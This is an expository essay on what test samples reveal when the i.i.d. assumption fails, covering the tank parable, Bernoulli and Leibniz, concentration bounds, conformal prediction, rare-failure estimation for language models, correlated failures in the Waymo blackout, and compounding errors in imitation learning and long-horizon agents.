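# What samples from one environment tell us about another: the i.i.d. assumption, changed environments and transfer in AI

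## Drawing balls from barrels: the question and the terms it needs

When developers test an AI system and then release it, they reason from cases they have seen to cases they have not. Statistics offers strong guarantees for that step, usually on the condition that the old and new cases are independent draws from the same source. Statisticians call this condition i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". Real environments seldom meet it exactly. Hospitals replace their equipment, users think of new things to ask for, and systems are often used in places where their developers never collected any data. Researchers in statistics, machine learning and AI safety all ask how much the old cases still reveal about the new ones once the environment has changed somewhat.

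Someone draws a thousand balls from a barrel of coloured balls, putting each one back and stirring before the next draw, and counts 970 white and 30 red. That is good evidence that about 3 percent of the balls in the barrel are red. A month later, the same factory fills a second barrel with the same kind of machine. Perhaps 3 percent of its balls are red too, but the machine may have drifted to 10 percent, or a worker may have added some green balls, a colour that never came up in the thousand draws. The draws cannot rule out either change, because they all came from the first barrel. Expecting about 3 percent in the second barrel requires a further assumption about how the factory fills barrels, and the draws are evidence about the second barrel only to the extent that this assumption is sound.

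In AI, each ball is a case, such as a photograph to classify, an email to sort or a request from a user. A white ball is a case the system handles correctly, and a red ball is one it gets wrong. The first barrel holds the cases available for training and testing, and the second holds those the system meets in use. Unlike a real ball's colour, which is fixed, a case's colour depends on the system, so retraining can change it. Testers therefore count only balls that played no part in training, because a system can memorise the answers to its training cases, and a long run of white among those would then mean little.

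### The terms

A *distribution* gives the probability that an environment will produce each possible case. For a spam filter at a university, the probability might be 90 percent for personal mail and 10 percent for newsletters. Draws are *i.i.d.* when they all come from the same distribution and none affects another. Emails picked at random from a year's archive are close to i.i.d., but emails taken in order of arrival are not, because a single spam campaign can deliver a hundred near-copies within an hour.

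*Loss* is the cost of an error on one case. The simplest scheme charges 1 for a misfiled email and 0 for a correctly filed one. *Risk* is the average loss over a distribution. With $f$ for the filter, $x$ for an email, $y$ for its correct label, $\ell$ for the loss and $P$ for the distribution, the risk is

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average that weights each email by its probability under $P$. The subscript matters, because a filter has no risk on its own, only a risk under some distribution. Suppose the filter misfiles 1 percent of personal mail and 21 percent of newsletters. At the university its risk is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.21 = 0.03, or about 30 red balls in a thousand. At a marketing firm where newsletters make up half the mail, its risk is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.11. The filter is the same, and it is no more error-prone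 than before on either kind of mail.

The university's mail is the *source distribution*, the one the data came from. The firm's mail is the *target distribution*, the one the system will be used on. Any difference between the two is a *distribution shift*; here, newsletters rise from 10 to 50 percent of the mail. *Transfer* is the performance or knowledge gained on the source that also holds on the target. The filter's 99 percent accuracy on personal mail transfers to the firm, but its overall accuracy of 97 percent does not.

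The word "generalise" can refer to success on new draws from the same barrel or on draws from a different one. According to the online reference entry *Distributional Shifts*, theorists use the i.i.d. assumption to prove that a method generalises well, while people who say in practice that a model generalises well mean that it copes with new data from a somewhat different distribution. An example in *Broadening the training set for alignment* shows how little the theorists' sense can require. Developers photograph a set of forks from many angles and in many lights, train a network on most of the pictures and test it on the angles and lights they held back. This is still an i.i.d. test, at least if they chose the held-back pictures at random. A fork whose design appears in none of the photographs would come from another barrel.

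### The network that learned the weather

AI researchers have long taught this distinction with a story about tanks. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a full version in his August 2008 essay *Magical Categories*. The US Army wants to detect camouflaged tanks with a neural network, a program that adjusts its internal weights until its outputs match a set of labelled examples. Researchers take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They train the network on half of each set until it labels all of those correctly. It might only have memorised those hundred answers, so they test it on the other hundred photographs, and it gets every one right. The Pentagon then runs its own tests and finds that the network does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny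 ones.

In this version the researchers made no error in their test. The hundred photographs they held back ruled out memorisation, but could not show whether the network was responding to tanks or to clouds, because the two always appeared together in the barrel the researchers drew from. The Pentagon drew from a different barrel, in which tanks and clouds did not always appear together.

Yudkowsky warns that the parable "might or might not be fact" and that he never found an original source. Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher who looked for one, concludes in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* that the event probably never happened. Branwen collected dozens of tellings, and they disagree on nearly everything. The tanks are American, Soviet or plywood. The giveaway is cloud in one telling, the angle of the shadows in another, and a roll of film developed too dark in a third. The earliest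 printed version that Branwen found is a 1992 article by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, in which the tanks were photographed in sunshine rather than under cloud. The brothers called the story a legend, but Hubert Dreyfus omitted that word when he repeated it in a book the same year.

The most likely origin of the tank story is a question from an audience member. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote to Yudkowsky in 2013 that he had attended a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, on a network that could pick out tanks in a picture. Fredkin suggested at the talk that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Branwen connects the talk with work on aerial photographs at the company Philco-Ford in 1962 and 1963. This link is a conjecture, but if it is right, the real project is a poor example of the failure Fredkin suggested.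 Its engineers processed their images in a way that removed overall brightness, their published paper reports no such failure, and the Army thought well enough of the results to classify them.

Branwen also noticed that different versions of the story illustrate two different faults. In some, the network overfits, meaning that it learns accidental features of its training pictures and fails on new pictures of the same kind. An ordinary held-out test would have exposed this. In others, including Yudkowsky's, the network passes that test but fails on pictures from elsewhere. Only the second fault involves a change of barrel. Branwen accepts that such faults occur but thinks the story exaggerates them, and would prefer that teachers use real cases. The story only has to be possible to illustrate what could go wrong, but it isn't evidence of how often networks fail in this way.

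Yudkowsky concludes from it that, in general, if the training problems and the real problems differ even slightly in context, so that they do not come from the same i.i.d. process, then "there is no statistical guarantee from past success to future success". He adds that good results under the training conditions do not change this. He says the problem can be solved in principle by deep methods, which the essay does not describe, but that no patch will fix it.

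The claim is that statistics cannot guarantee that a system will keep working well in a new setting, though it may. Commenters on a blog post, *guarantee is another word for assumption* (2019), discussed what such guarantees depend on. An algorithm for sorting data into clusters can be guaranteed to finish within a certain number of steps, with hardly any assumptions beyond a statement of the problem. Guarantees about the accuracy of an estimate or a prediction, however, depend on a model of where the data came from. The commenters' example was the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many draws follow a bell curve. In its simple form, it requires i.i.d. draws with a finite mean and variance.

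Yudkowsky was criticising a proposal published in 2001 by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, which was to train machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then build what they had learned into more intelligent machines as their values. Yudkowsky objected that many different rules fit the same labelled examples, and that a rule which agrees with people about every photograph of a smile may still count a microscopic model of a smiling face as a smile. His second example needs no exotic technology. An AI that learns the difference between living and dead people from pictures of ancient Greece has seen nothing that bears on whether switching off a patient's life support is killing. That case is a green ball in the barrel example, because nobody in ancient Greece was on life support.

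### Leibniz's new diseases

The philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz raised the worry about green balls against the Basel mathematician Jacob Bernoulli in 1703, in letters available in English as *Correspondence Regarding the Art of Conjecturing*. According to *The difficult birth of stochastics* (Mattmüller, 2014), Bernoulli had done most of his work on probability between 1684 and 1690, but his book appeared only in 1713, eight years after his death.

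Bernoulli wrote to Leibniz in October 1703 that anyone can work out the chance of a seven with two dice, because the faces can be counted. But nobody can count the ways in which a man of twenty might die before a man of sixty. Bernoulli proposed to learn such chances from records. If the younger man outlived the older in a thousand observed pairs and died first in five hundred, one could safely enough conclude that the younger man is twice as likely to outlive the older as to die first. Bernoulli had also proved that with enough observations the estimate becomes as trustworthy as anyone demands.

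Leibniz answered in December. Nature has its habits, he wrote, but they hold only for the most part, and the next observation may depart from the rule that all earlier ones followed. "New diseases continually inundate the human race", he noted, so no number of recorded deaths can limit how the world may change. *Promoting and Perfecting the ars conjectandi* (Beeley, 2025) traces his resistance partly to his experience as a lawyer and diplomat, which had taught him that two cases rarely have the same circumstances. Leibniz also argued from geometry that infinitely many curves pass through a comet's observed positions, besides the simple one astronomers fit to them.

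In his reply of April 1704, Bernoulli described an urn holding white and black pebbles, twice as many white as black. An observer who does not know the ratio draws one pebble at a time and puts each back. Bernoulli could calculate how many draws would make it a thousand times more probable than not that the observed ratio lay between 199:100 and 201:100. He argued that the same method applies to a human body in place of the urn and the seeds of disease in place of the pebbles. He partly conceded the objection about the comet. A fifth point on a parabola excludes infinitely many curves that four points allowed, but he admitted that the inference would be flimsy without the assumption that nature prefers simple curves. He thought that assumption was correct, though it does not come from the observed points.

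Bernoulli gave a shorter answer to the objection about new diseases, and repeated it publicly in *The Art of Conjecturing* as a reply to unnamed learned critics. He conceded that diseases multiply over time, and that anyone who used present-day observations to draw conclusions about the time of the patriarchs before the Flood would be badly wrong. But he wrote that this means only that we must make new observations, just as we would if the number of tokens in the urn changed.

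That reply grants Leibniz's main point, that counts from the old urn describe the old urn. Drawing again is sound advice for someone who keeps a register of deaths, which gets new entries every week. It helps less when a decision has to be made before the new draws arrive, and it leaves open how useful the old counts are in the meantime, though both men thought they had some use. Leibniz allowed that an empirical estimate would be useful and sufficient in practice, even if it could never be perfect. Bernoulli's choice of the patriarchs as his example suggests that he expected the error to grow with the distance between the two populations, but he gave no way to measure that distance.

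## What a sample guarantees about the barrel it came from

Mathematicians now call Bernoulli's result about the urn the law of large numbers. Under this law, the average of i.i.d. draws approaches the average of the distribution as the number of draws grows. Anyone deciding whether to release a system needs to know how far off an estimate may be after a particular number of draws, such as a thousand, and the law alone does not provide that figure.

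### A margin of error

The statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved a simple bound in 1963 that supplies it. Let the loss on each case lie between 0 and 1, let $R$ be the risk, and let $\hat R_n$ be the average loss on $n$ i.i.d. test cases. Then for any margin $t > 0$,

$$\Pr\big(|\hat R_n - R| \ge t\big) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives $t = \sqrt{\ln(40)/(2n)}$, which is 0.043 for a thousand draws. A tester who counted 30 failures in 1,000 cases can therefore report a failure rate of 3 percent, plus or minus 4.3 points, at 95 percent confidence. The confidence level means that if many testers each drew their own thousand balls and calculated a range this way, at least 95 percent of the ranges would contain the true rate. Halving the margin takes four times as many draws, however large the barrel is.

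The range is wide because Hoeffding's inequality holds for every distribution of losses between 0 and 1, including the one where half the balls are red and the count varies most. When each case either passes or fails, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution, so a tester can calculate exactly which failure rates make a count of 30 reasonably likely. Those rates run from about 2 to 4.3 percent. Hoeffding's inequality is still useful because it also covers graded losses and its simple form is easy to apply to many rules at once.

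The two halves of "independent and identically distributed" do different work in the proof. Write $Z_i$ for the loss on case $i$ minus its expected value. For any $s > 0$, independence turns the average of a product into a product of averages:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{s(Z_1+\dots+Z_n)}\big] = \mathbb{E}[e^{sZ_1}]\cdots\mathbb{E}[e^{sZ_n}] \le e^{ns^2/8}.$$

The last step holds because each loss stays between 0 and 1, which limits each factor to $e^{s^2/8}$. If large total errors were common, the left-hand side would be large, so they must be rare. The chance that the total reaches $nt$ is at most $e^{-snt+ns^2/8}$, and choosing $s = 4t$ gives $e^{-2nt^2}$. The leading factor of 2 in the inequality covers errors in the other direction. If the thousand test emails are all copies of one message, the product step fails, and the thousand results give no more information than one.

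This argument doesn't require the draws to be identically distributed. Suppose 500 balls come from a barrel with 1 percent red and 500 from a barrel with 5 percent red. The sample average will still be close to its expected value of 3 percent, but neither barrel has that rate. The tester needs identical distributions to conclude that the average describes the barrel the next ball will come from.

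### When the sample contains no failures

If the failure rate is $p$, the probability that $n$ independent draws all come up white is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5 percent when $p$ is about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after $n$ draws without a failure, the rate is at most about $3/n$ at 95 percent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 clean draws the limit is 0.1 percent, so a system used a million times a day could still fail 1,000 times a day.

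Safety evaluations of AI do produce clean results of this size. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites one that found no instance of a certain misbehaviour in 2,800 runs of a model, which by the rule of three is compatible with a rate of about 0.1 percent. The paper's own example is a small language model, Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned (trained further) to write secure code for comparing two secret passwords or tokens. The model fails when it writes an ordinary equality test, because the time such a test takes can leak information about the secret. In 2,000 attempts, both the original model and the fine-tuned one typically produced no failures, so those attempts could not show whether the extra training had helped. It took a few hundred thousand attempts to show that it had.

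Rare failures take many draws to measure because the relative precision of the estimated rate depends on how many failures the sample contains. With $k$ failures, the typical error is about $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the rate itself, so an estimate good to within 10 percent needs about 100 failures. Collecting that many takes about 10,000 draws if one case in a hundred fails, and ten million if one in a hundred thousand does.

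### Choosing a rule with the data

These bounds apply to a single rule that the tester fixed before drawing the sample, but developers usually compare many rules on the data and keep the one that does best. Suppose a million spam filters each sort mail by tossing a coin. On ten test emails, about a thousand will get every answer right, and a developer who picks one of those will have a filter with a perfect score and a true accuracy of 50 percent. Hoeffding's inequality is correct for each filter taken separately, but picking the best score selects filters that scored well above their true accuracy by chance.

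The remedy is to demand that the margin hold for all the rules at once. The chance that at least one of several things happens is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. For $M$ rules, then, the chance that any of the estimates is off by $t$ or more is at most $2Me^{-2nt^2}$, and the margin at 95 percent confidence becomes

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/0.05)}{2n}}.$$

With a million rules and 10,000 draws this is about 3 points, compared with 1.4 points for one fixed rule. The increase is surprisingly small because the number of rules enters only through its logarithm. Still, picking the rule with the best score can overstate its accuracy. On 10,000 emails, the luckiest of a million coin-tossing filters would typically score a little over 52 percent, though each is right only half the time on average. Since every estimate is within 3 points of the truth, the rule with the best score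 is at most 6 points worse than the best rule in the set. The bound is too pessimistic when the rules make mostly the same mistakes, because adding up each rule's chance of a misleading score counts the overlaps many times.

Developers can avoid this problem with a separate test set, because they choose the rule before they look at the test cases. They lose this advantage if they try a thousand versions on the same test set and release the one that scores best.

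A neural network's weights can take so many values that counting rules is of little help, so theorists use other measures of how flexible a set of rules is. One is Rademacher complexity, which is how closely, on average, the best-fitting rule in the set can match labels assigned to the sample by coin toss. If no rule in the set can match random labels well, a rule that matches the real labels has probably found a pattern that holds throughout the barrel. The blog post *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning* uses this idea to discuss Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories*. It explains that sets with a moderate number of adjustable parameters usually have low complexity, so the rule that does best in training will also do nearly as well as possible on the test. The post concedes that Yudkowsky's objection about changed contexts still applies.

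### Guarantees that need only exchangeability

Some guarantees hold without independence. Draws are *exchangeable* when every order of the same results is equally probable. I.i.d. draws are exchangeable. So are draws made without putting the balls back, even though each red ball removed makes the next ball slightly less likely to be red.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give another example, an urn that the mathematician George Pólya studied. In its simplest form, it starts with one red and one white ball, and after each draw the experimenter returns the ball along with another of the same colour. Red then white and white then red both have probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. Yet the draws depend heavily on each other, because each red drawn makes later reds more likely. After a thousand draws, every count of reds from 0 to 1,000 is equally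 likely, even though each draw, considered in advance, has an even chance of being red. Hoeffding's inequality fails badly here, because it would put the proportion of reds close to one half.

If 100 numbers are exchangeable and all different, the last one is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. Conformal prediction uses this fact to produce *prediction sets*, which contain the right answer at a rate the user chooses. Suppose a courier company wants to predict a range of times for each delivery, so that 90 percent of the ranges contain the actual delivery time. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, works as follows.

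1. Train a model to predict delivery times on one set of past deliveries, and then leave it unchanged.
2. Run it on 99 other deliveries and record each error, in minutes.
3. Sort the errors and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 12 minutes. In general, for $n$ deliveries and a target rate of $1-\alpha$, take the error at position $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up.
4. For a new delivery, give the model's prediction plus or minus 12 minutes.

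The error on the new delivery and the other 99 errors are exchangeable, so the new error has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest of the 100. The true time falls within the range exactly when the new error is among those 90. (Ties can only raise the chance.) This argument doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, so the guarantee holds even for a terrible model, though its large errors make the ranges too wide to be useful. The same method works for answers that are not numbers, with each error replaced by a score for how improbable an answer is under the model. The prediction set then contains every answer that scores below the threshold.

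The sample still limits what the company can ask for. To get ranges that are right 99.9 percent of the time, it would have to use the 100th smallest error in step 3, but it has only 99 errors. The only range guaranteed to be right that often is therefore one containing every possible time. The company would need at least 999 recorded deliveries to get a narrower range with the same guarantee.

Where the guarantee holds, it is an average over both the 99 recorded deliveries and the new ones, so an unlucky set of records can give ranges that are right less than 90 percent of the time. If the deliveries are i.i.d., the rate varies around 90 percent from one set of 99 records to another, with a standard deviation of about 3 points. The guarantee also averages over kinds of delivery. Ranges that are right for 95 percent of city deliveries and 45 percent of rural ones meet the target if nine deliveries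 in ten are in the city. The university's spam filter had the same weakness with newsletters. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe methods that achieve the chosen rate within large groups of cases, but they also show that some stronger guarantees, closer to a guarantee for each individual case, are impossible without further assumptions.

### Failures too rare for the sample

An average can also hide failures that are rare but disastrous. Language models are trained to reduce their average loss, and Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that a model trained this way can still produce very bad outputs on a few unusual inputs. They study probabilities between one in a hundred thousand and one in a billion, which plain sampling cannot measure without an impractical number of samples. One method they build on splits a rare event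 into a chain of more common ones. A one-in-a-million event might consist of six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of happening once the previous stage has happened, and a thousand draws are plenty to measure each stage.

Another remedy is to draw from a barrel with more red balls. *Importance sampling* does this, then weights each red ball by how much rarer it is in the original barrel. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses deliberately unsafe versions of a model this way, and can estimate harmful output rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Reichherzer and colleagues use a similar method for failures that fine-tuning has suppressed. They reverse the changes that fine-tuning made to the model's word probabilities, keep going past the model as it was before fine-tuning until failures are common enough to count, and then extrapolate back to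 the fine-tuned model's failure rate. In 37 of 41 tests, their estimate was within a factor of three of a direct measurement. Both methods depend on the altered model failing in the same ways as the real one.

These techniques estimate failure rates on inputs that the tester has or can generate. A developer also wants to know about the worst of the many inputs that will arrive after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict this from a small test. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a request that a model refuses once may get a harmful answer on another try. Their method therefore uses the *elicitation probability* of a request, which is the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour. If neither of two requests produces that behaviour in a test, a simple count of harmful answers treats them the same, even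 if one has an elicitation probability of one in a hundred and the other of one in a billion.

The method first measures the elicitation probability $p$ of every request in the test and converts it to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$. It then takes the ten highest scores and compares each with the fraction $S$ of requests that score higher. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reason to expect that for high scores

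$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b,$$

which is a straight line. The forecaster fits the line to the ten points and extends it. The score at which $S$ falls to one in 90,000 is the forecast for the worst of 90,000 requests.

Jones and colleagues tested this on computer-written requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 requests for each. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent when they went from 900 requests to 90,000. Some misses were much larger, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The forecast was too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72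 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

They also found that the total risk can be high even when no single request is likely to produce a harmful answer. If 50,000 requests each have a one in 10,000 chance of doing so, the chance of at least one harmful answer is over 99 percent.

The forecasts assume that the test requests and the later ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and that users find new uses for it. But Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the forecasts can fail even when the distribution stays the same. The forecasts also need the line to stay straight far beyond the test data, and the test to include the kinds of request that will turn out worst. If one request in a hundred million makes a model misbehave, ten billion requests after release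 will include about a hundred of these. A test of a million will probably include none, and a line fitted to the ordinary requests gives no information about the rare ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum checked the method on real messages to chatbots that had been marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst message was too low for all eleven models. They propose fine-tuning the model so that its worst scores fall nearer the line, which on these messages cut the squared error of the forecast for one small model to about a third. They also prove that when the test and later requests come from different distributions, the gap between their worst scores can be arbitrarily large with enough requests, even if the distributions are arbitrarily close by two standard measures of distance.

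## When draws depend on each other or on the system's own actions

Hoeffding's inequality holds when test cases are independent but fails when they are all copies of one case. The cases in most test sets are partly dependent, and a formula gives the number of independent cases each set is equivalent to.

### Prompts from the same template

Testers often write prompts for a language model by filling in templates, such as a request for medical advice in which only the patient's age and symptoms vary. Suppose they make 10,000 prompts from 50 templates, 200 from each. A model that mishandles one prompt is more likely to mishandle others from the same template. The correlation $r$ between results from the same template is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical.

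Let each result have variance $\sigma^2$, and let each template produce $m$ prompts. The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances, plus a covariance of $r\sigma^2$ for each of the $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs. The number of failures from one template therefore has variance

$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)r\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)r].$$

Independent results would have variance $m\sigma^2$. Survey statisticians call the extra factor, $1+(m-1)r$, the *design effect*. Dividing the number of cases by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent cases that would be equally informative. If $r$ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the 10,000 prompts are as informative as about 480 independent ones. For a failure rate near 3 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points, instead of the 0.3 that independent prompts would give.

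Writing more prompts from the same templates hardly helps. With 50 templates and a correlation of 0.1 within each template, the effective sample size cannot exceed 50/0.1 = 500. Spreading 10,000 prompts over 500 templates would raise it to about 3,400. These figures assume that the testers picked their templates at random from the kinds of request that users make.

A test with no failures can mislead even more. Suppose one template in a hundred makes the model fail every time, and the others never do. The true failure rate is 1 percent, but 50 templates picked at random have a 60 percent chance of including none that cause failures. The tester would then see 10,000 successes and, by wrongly applying the rule of three, conclude that the failure rate is below 0.03 percent.

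Correlation causes a different problem after release, because failures can arrive together even when they are no more common on average. Imagine 1,000 driverless taxis that each need human help 1 percent of the time, so ten need it on average. If their needs are independent, the number needing help has a standard deviation of about 3, and a team that can help 25 cars at once will almost never fall behind. If the needs of any two cars have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is about 101 and the standard deviation is about 32. A company that tested its cars one at a time would measure the same 1 percent in both cases.

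### The San Francisco blackout

The taxi company Waymo ran into this problem on Saturday, December 20, 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had about 1,000 driverless cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car that is unsure can ask a remote worker, who advises on the safest action but does not take over the driving.

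Waymo explained what had happened three days later, in *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but some of them requested confirmation first. A spike in these requests created a backlog, and the waiting cars added to the congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when its service was new, and found that they worked in smaller outages. This time it had to suspend the service and have its cars pull over. San Francisco's mayor said the city had also received reports of Waymos blocking emergency vehicles.

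The rule for dark signals worked thousands of times that day, and the fallback had worked whenever requests were few. They failed together because one event led many cars to request help from the same team at the same moment. No test of one car at one dark signal could have exposed this. The failure did not require a new kind of situation either, since Waymo's engineers had planned for dark signals. Axios quoted Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, who said that California loses power all the time and that this was "not an edge case".

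Waiting cars can also delay each other. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if a company's system treats each car as independent. Smith also speculated that a poor method of sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone. Before Waymo gave its explanation, several experts had suspected that the cars lost their cellular connection, but Waymo did not mention this as a cause. Its remedy was to send the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively.

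### Errors that lead to unfamiliar states

The blackout was an outside event that affected many cars at once. A system that acts in steps can also create dependence, because each action helps determine the next case it encounters. Researchers have studied this most closely in *imitation learning*, which trains a *policy*, a rule that chooses an action in each state, to copy an expert.

Suppose a program learns to steer from recordings of a skilled driver, who nearly always stays in the middle of the lane. When the program drives, it makes a small error and drifts towards the edge. The recordings contain few examples from there, so it is now more likely to make another error, which may take it somewhere even less familiar. Testing the program on held-out recordings would not reveal the problem, because they contain the situations the skilled driver got into, not the ones the program's own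 steering leads to.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound on the damage that Ross and Bagnell had proved. Let $e$ be the average chance per step that the policy $\pi$ departs from the expert $\pi^*$, measured in the states that the expert visits. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the total costs $J$ over $T$ steps satisfy

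$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + eT^2.$$

With $e = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the policy can take up to 10 more bad steps than the expert. If errors did not compound, the limit would be $eT$, or 0.1. The worst case is a policy whose errors all fall at the start. It has a 10 percent chance of going wrong on the first step, and if it does, it loses all 100 steps. When errors are spread evenly over the run, the first one comes about halfway through on average, and the expected loss is about 5 steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) sketches the calculation for evenly spread errors and attributes the loss to an inability to get back on track after a mistake.

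Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It first trains a policy on the expert's recordings. The policy then drives, and the expert gives the right action for every state the policy reaches. DAgger adds these answers to the data, trains a new policy on everything collected, and repeats the process. The data soon include examples from the edge of the lane and the steering that brings a car back from it.

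With enough rounds, the extra cost falls to about $ueT$ plus a constant. Here $e$ is the error rate in the states that the policies reached, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When a good driver can return to the lane within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$. On a cliff road, where one wrong turn can ruin the rest of the run, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than the original guarantee. DAgger outperformed earlier methods in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros. Its main drawback is that it needs an expert to label the states, many of which no expert would have reached.

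*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, without further assumptions, a learner's expected shortfall relative to the expert must grow with $T^2$ in the worst case, even if the learner can question the expert throughout. But Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that simple copying often does better than the older analysis implied. They fix the number $n$ of recorded runs, whereas the older bound fixes the error rate per step. They also train with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving a low probability to the action the expert took. The chance that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in a run then shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, however long the run is. Since a departure can ruin at most $T$ steps, the expected shortfall grows only in proportion to $T$.

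This result requires that the expert always does the same thing in the same state, the learner can represent the expert's policy, and one policy serves for every step. If the learner needs a separate policy for each step, the loss can grow with $T^2$ again. When the assumptions hold, questioning the expert as DAgger does brings no further improvement in general. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs did not make the copies worse for a given number of recordings. Foster and colleagues still expect that copying is sometimes unstable in practice and that questioning the expert helps, for reasons that current theory is too coarse to capture. The bound of $eT^2$ also remains the right one for a tester who knows only the error rate on the expert's states.

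### Long tasks and error correction

Discussions of language models often include a simpler argument about compounding errors. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attributes its best-known form to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. If each token (a word or part of a word) has a probability $e$ of being wrong, then an answer of $n$ tokens is entirely correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. The same calculation applies to an *agent*, a model that carries out a task through a series of actions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that an agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has less than an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error.

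Even on these assumptions, long tasks need not be out of reach. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) works out how many steps a model can take before its chance of success falls to a chosen level $s$. With accuracy $p$ per step, the number is about

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

This gives an even chance of success on a task of 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy per step, 693 steps at 99.9 percent and about 6,900 at 99.99 percent. Each of these improvements is less than one percentage point and would barely show in a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long.

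The research organisation METR measures how long a task AI agents can complete. It estimates how long skilled humans take over each task, then finds the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls the agent's 50 percent *time horizon*. The horizon measures a task's difficulty, and the agent itself usually works several times faster than a human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. It was therefore wrong to conclude from $(1-e)^n$ that language models could not do long tasks.

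The formula could still be right if errors had only become very rare. But it assumes that a single error ruins the task and that the chance of an error is the same whatever happened before. An agent that checks its work violates both assumptions. It writes some code, runs a test that fails, and uses its next step for a repair it would not otherwise have made. Its action at that step depends on the earlier error, and this dependence helps it. If an agent errs on 1 percent of steps but repairs nine errors in ten before they do lasting harm, only about one step in a thousand causes lasting harm. Its feasible run then grows from 69 steps to nearly 700, with no change in its accuracy per step.

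*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* models this with three states, in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or unrecoverable. In that model, how long a run lasts depends mainly on how readily the agent detects and recovers from its errors. METR's earlier paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributed the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with improved reasoning and tool use. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) combined error correction with very small steps, each handled separately. Without any correction, a system would need an error rate below one per million steps to have an even chance of completing a million steps without an error.

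A majority vote is a simple way to correct errors. If three attempts at a step each have a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 0.03 percent of the time. But if all three attempts share the same misconception, the vote does not correct it.

Dependence between steps can also do harm, as it does to the learner at the edge of the lane. *ReflectPO* (2026) examined runs of the small model Qwen3-8B on two sets of tasks that require many steps. Errors occurred in 79 percent of the runs on one set and 96 percent on the other, and the model recovered from only 19 percent of its wrong steps. Results from a model this weak are little evidence about the systems with the longest horizons, but they show that agents do not automatically have the ability to recover.

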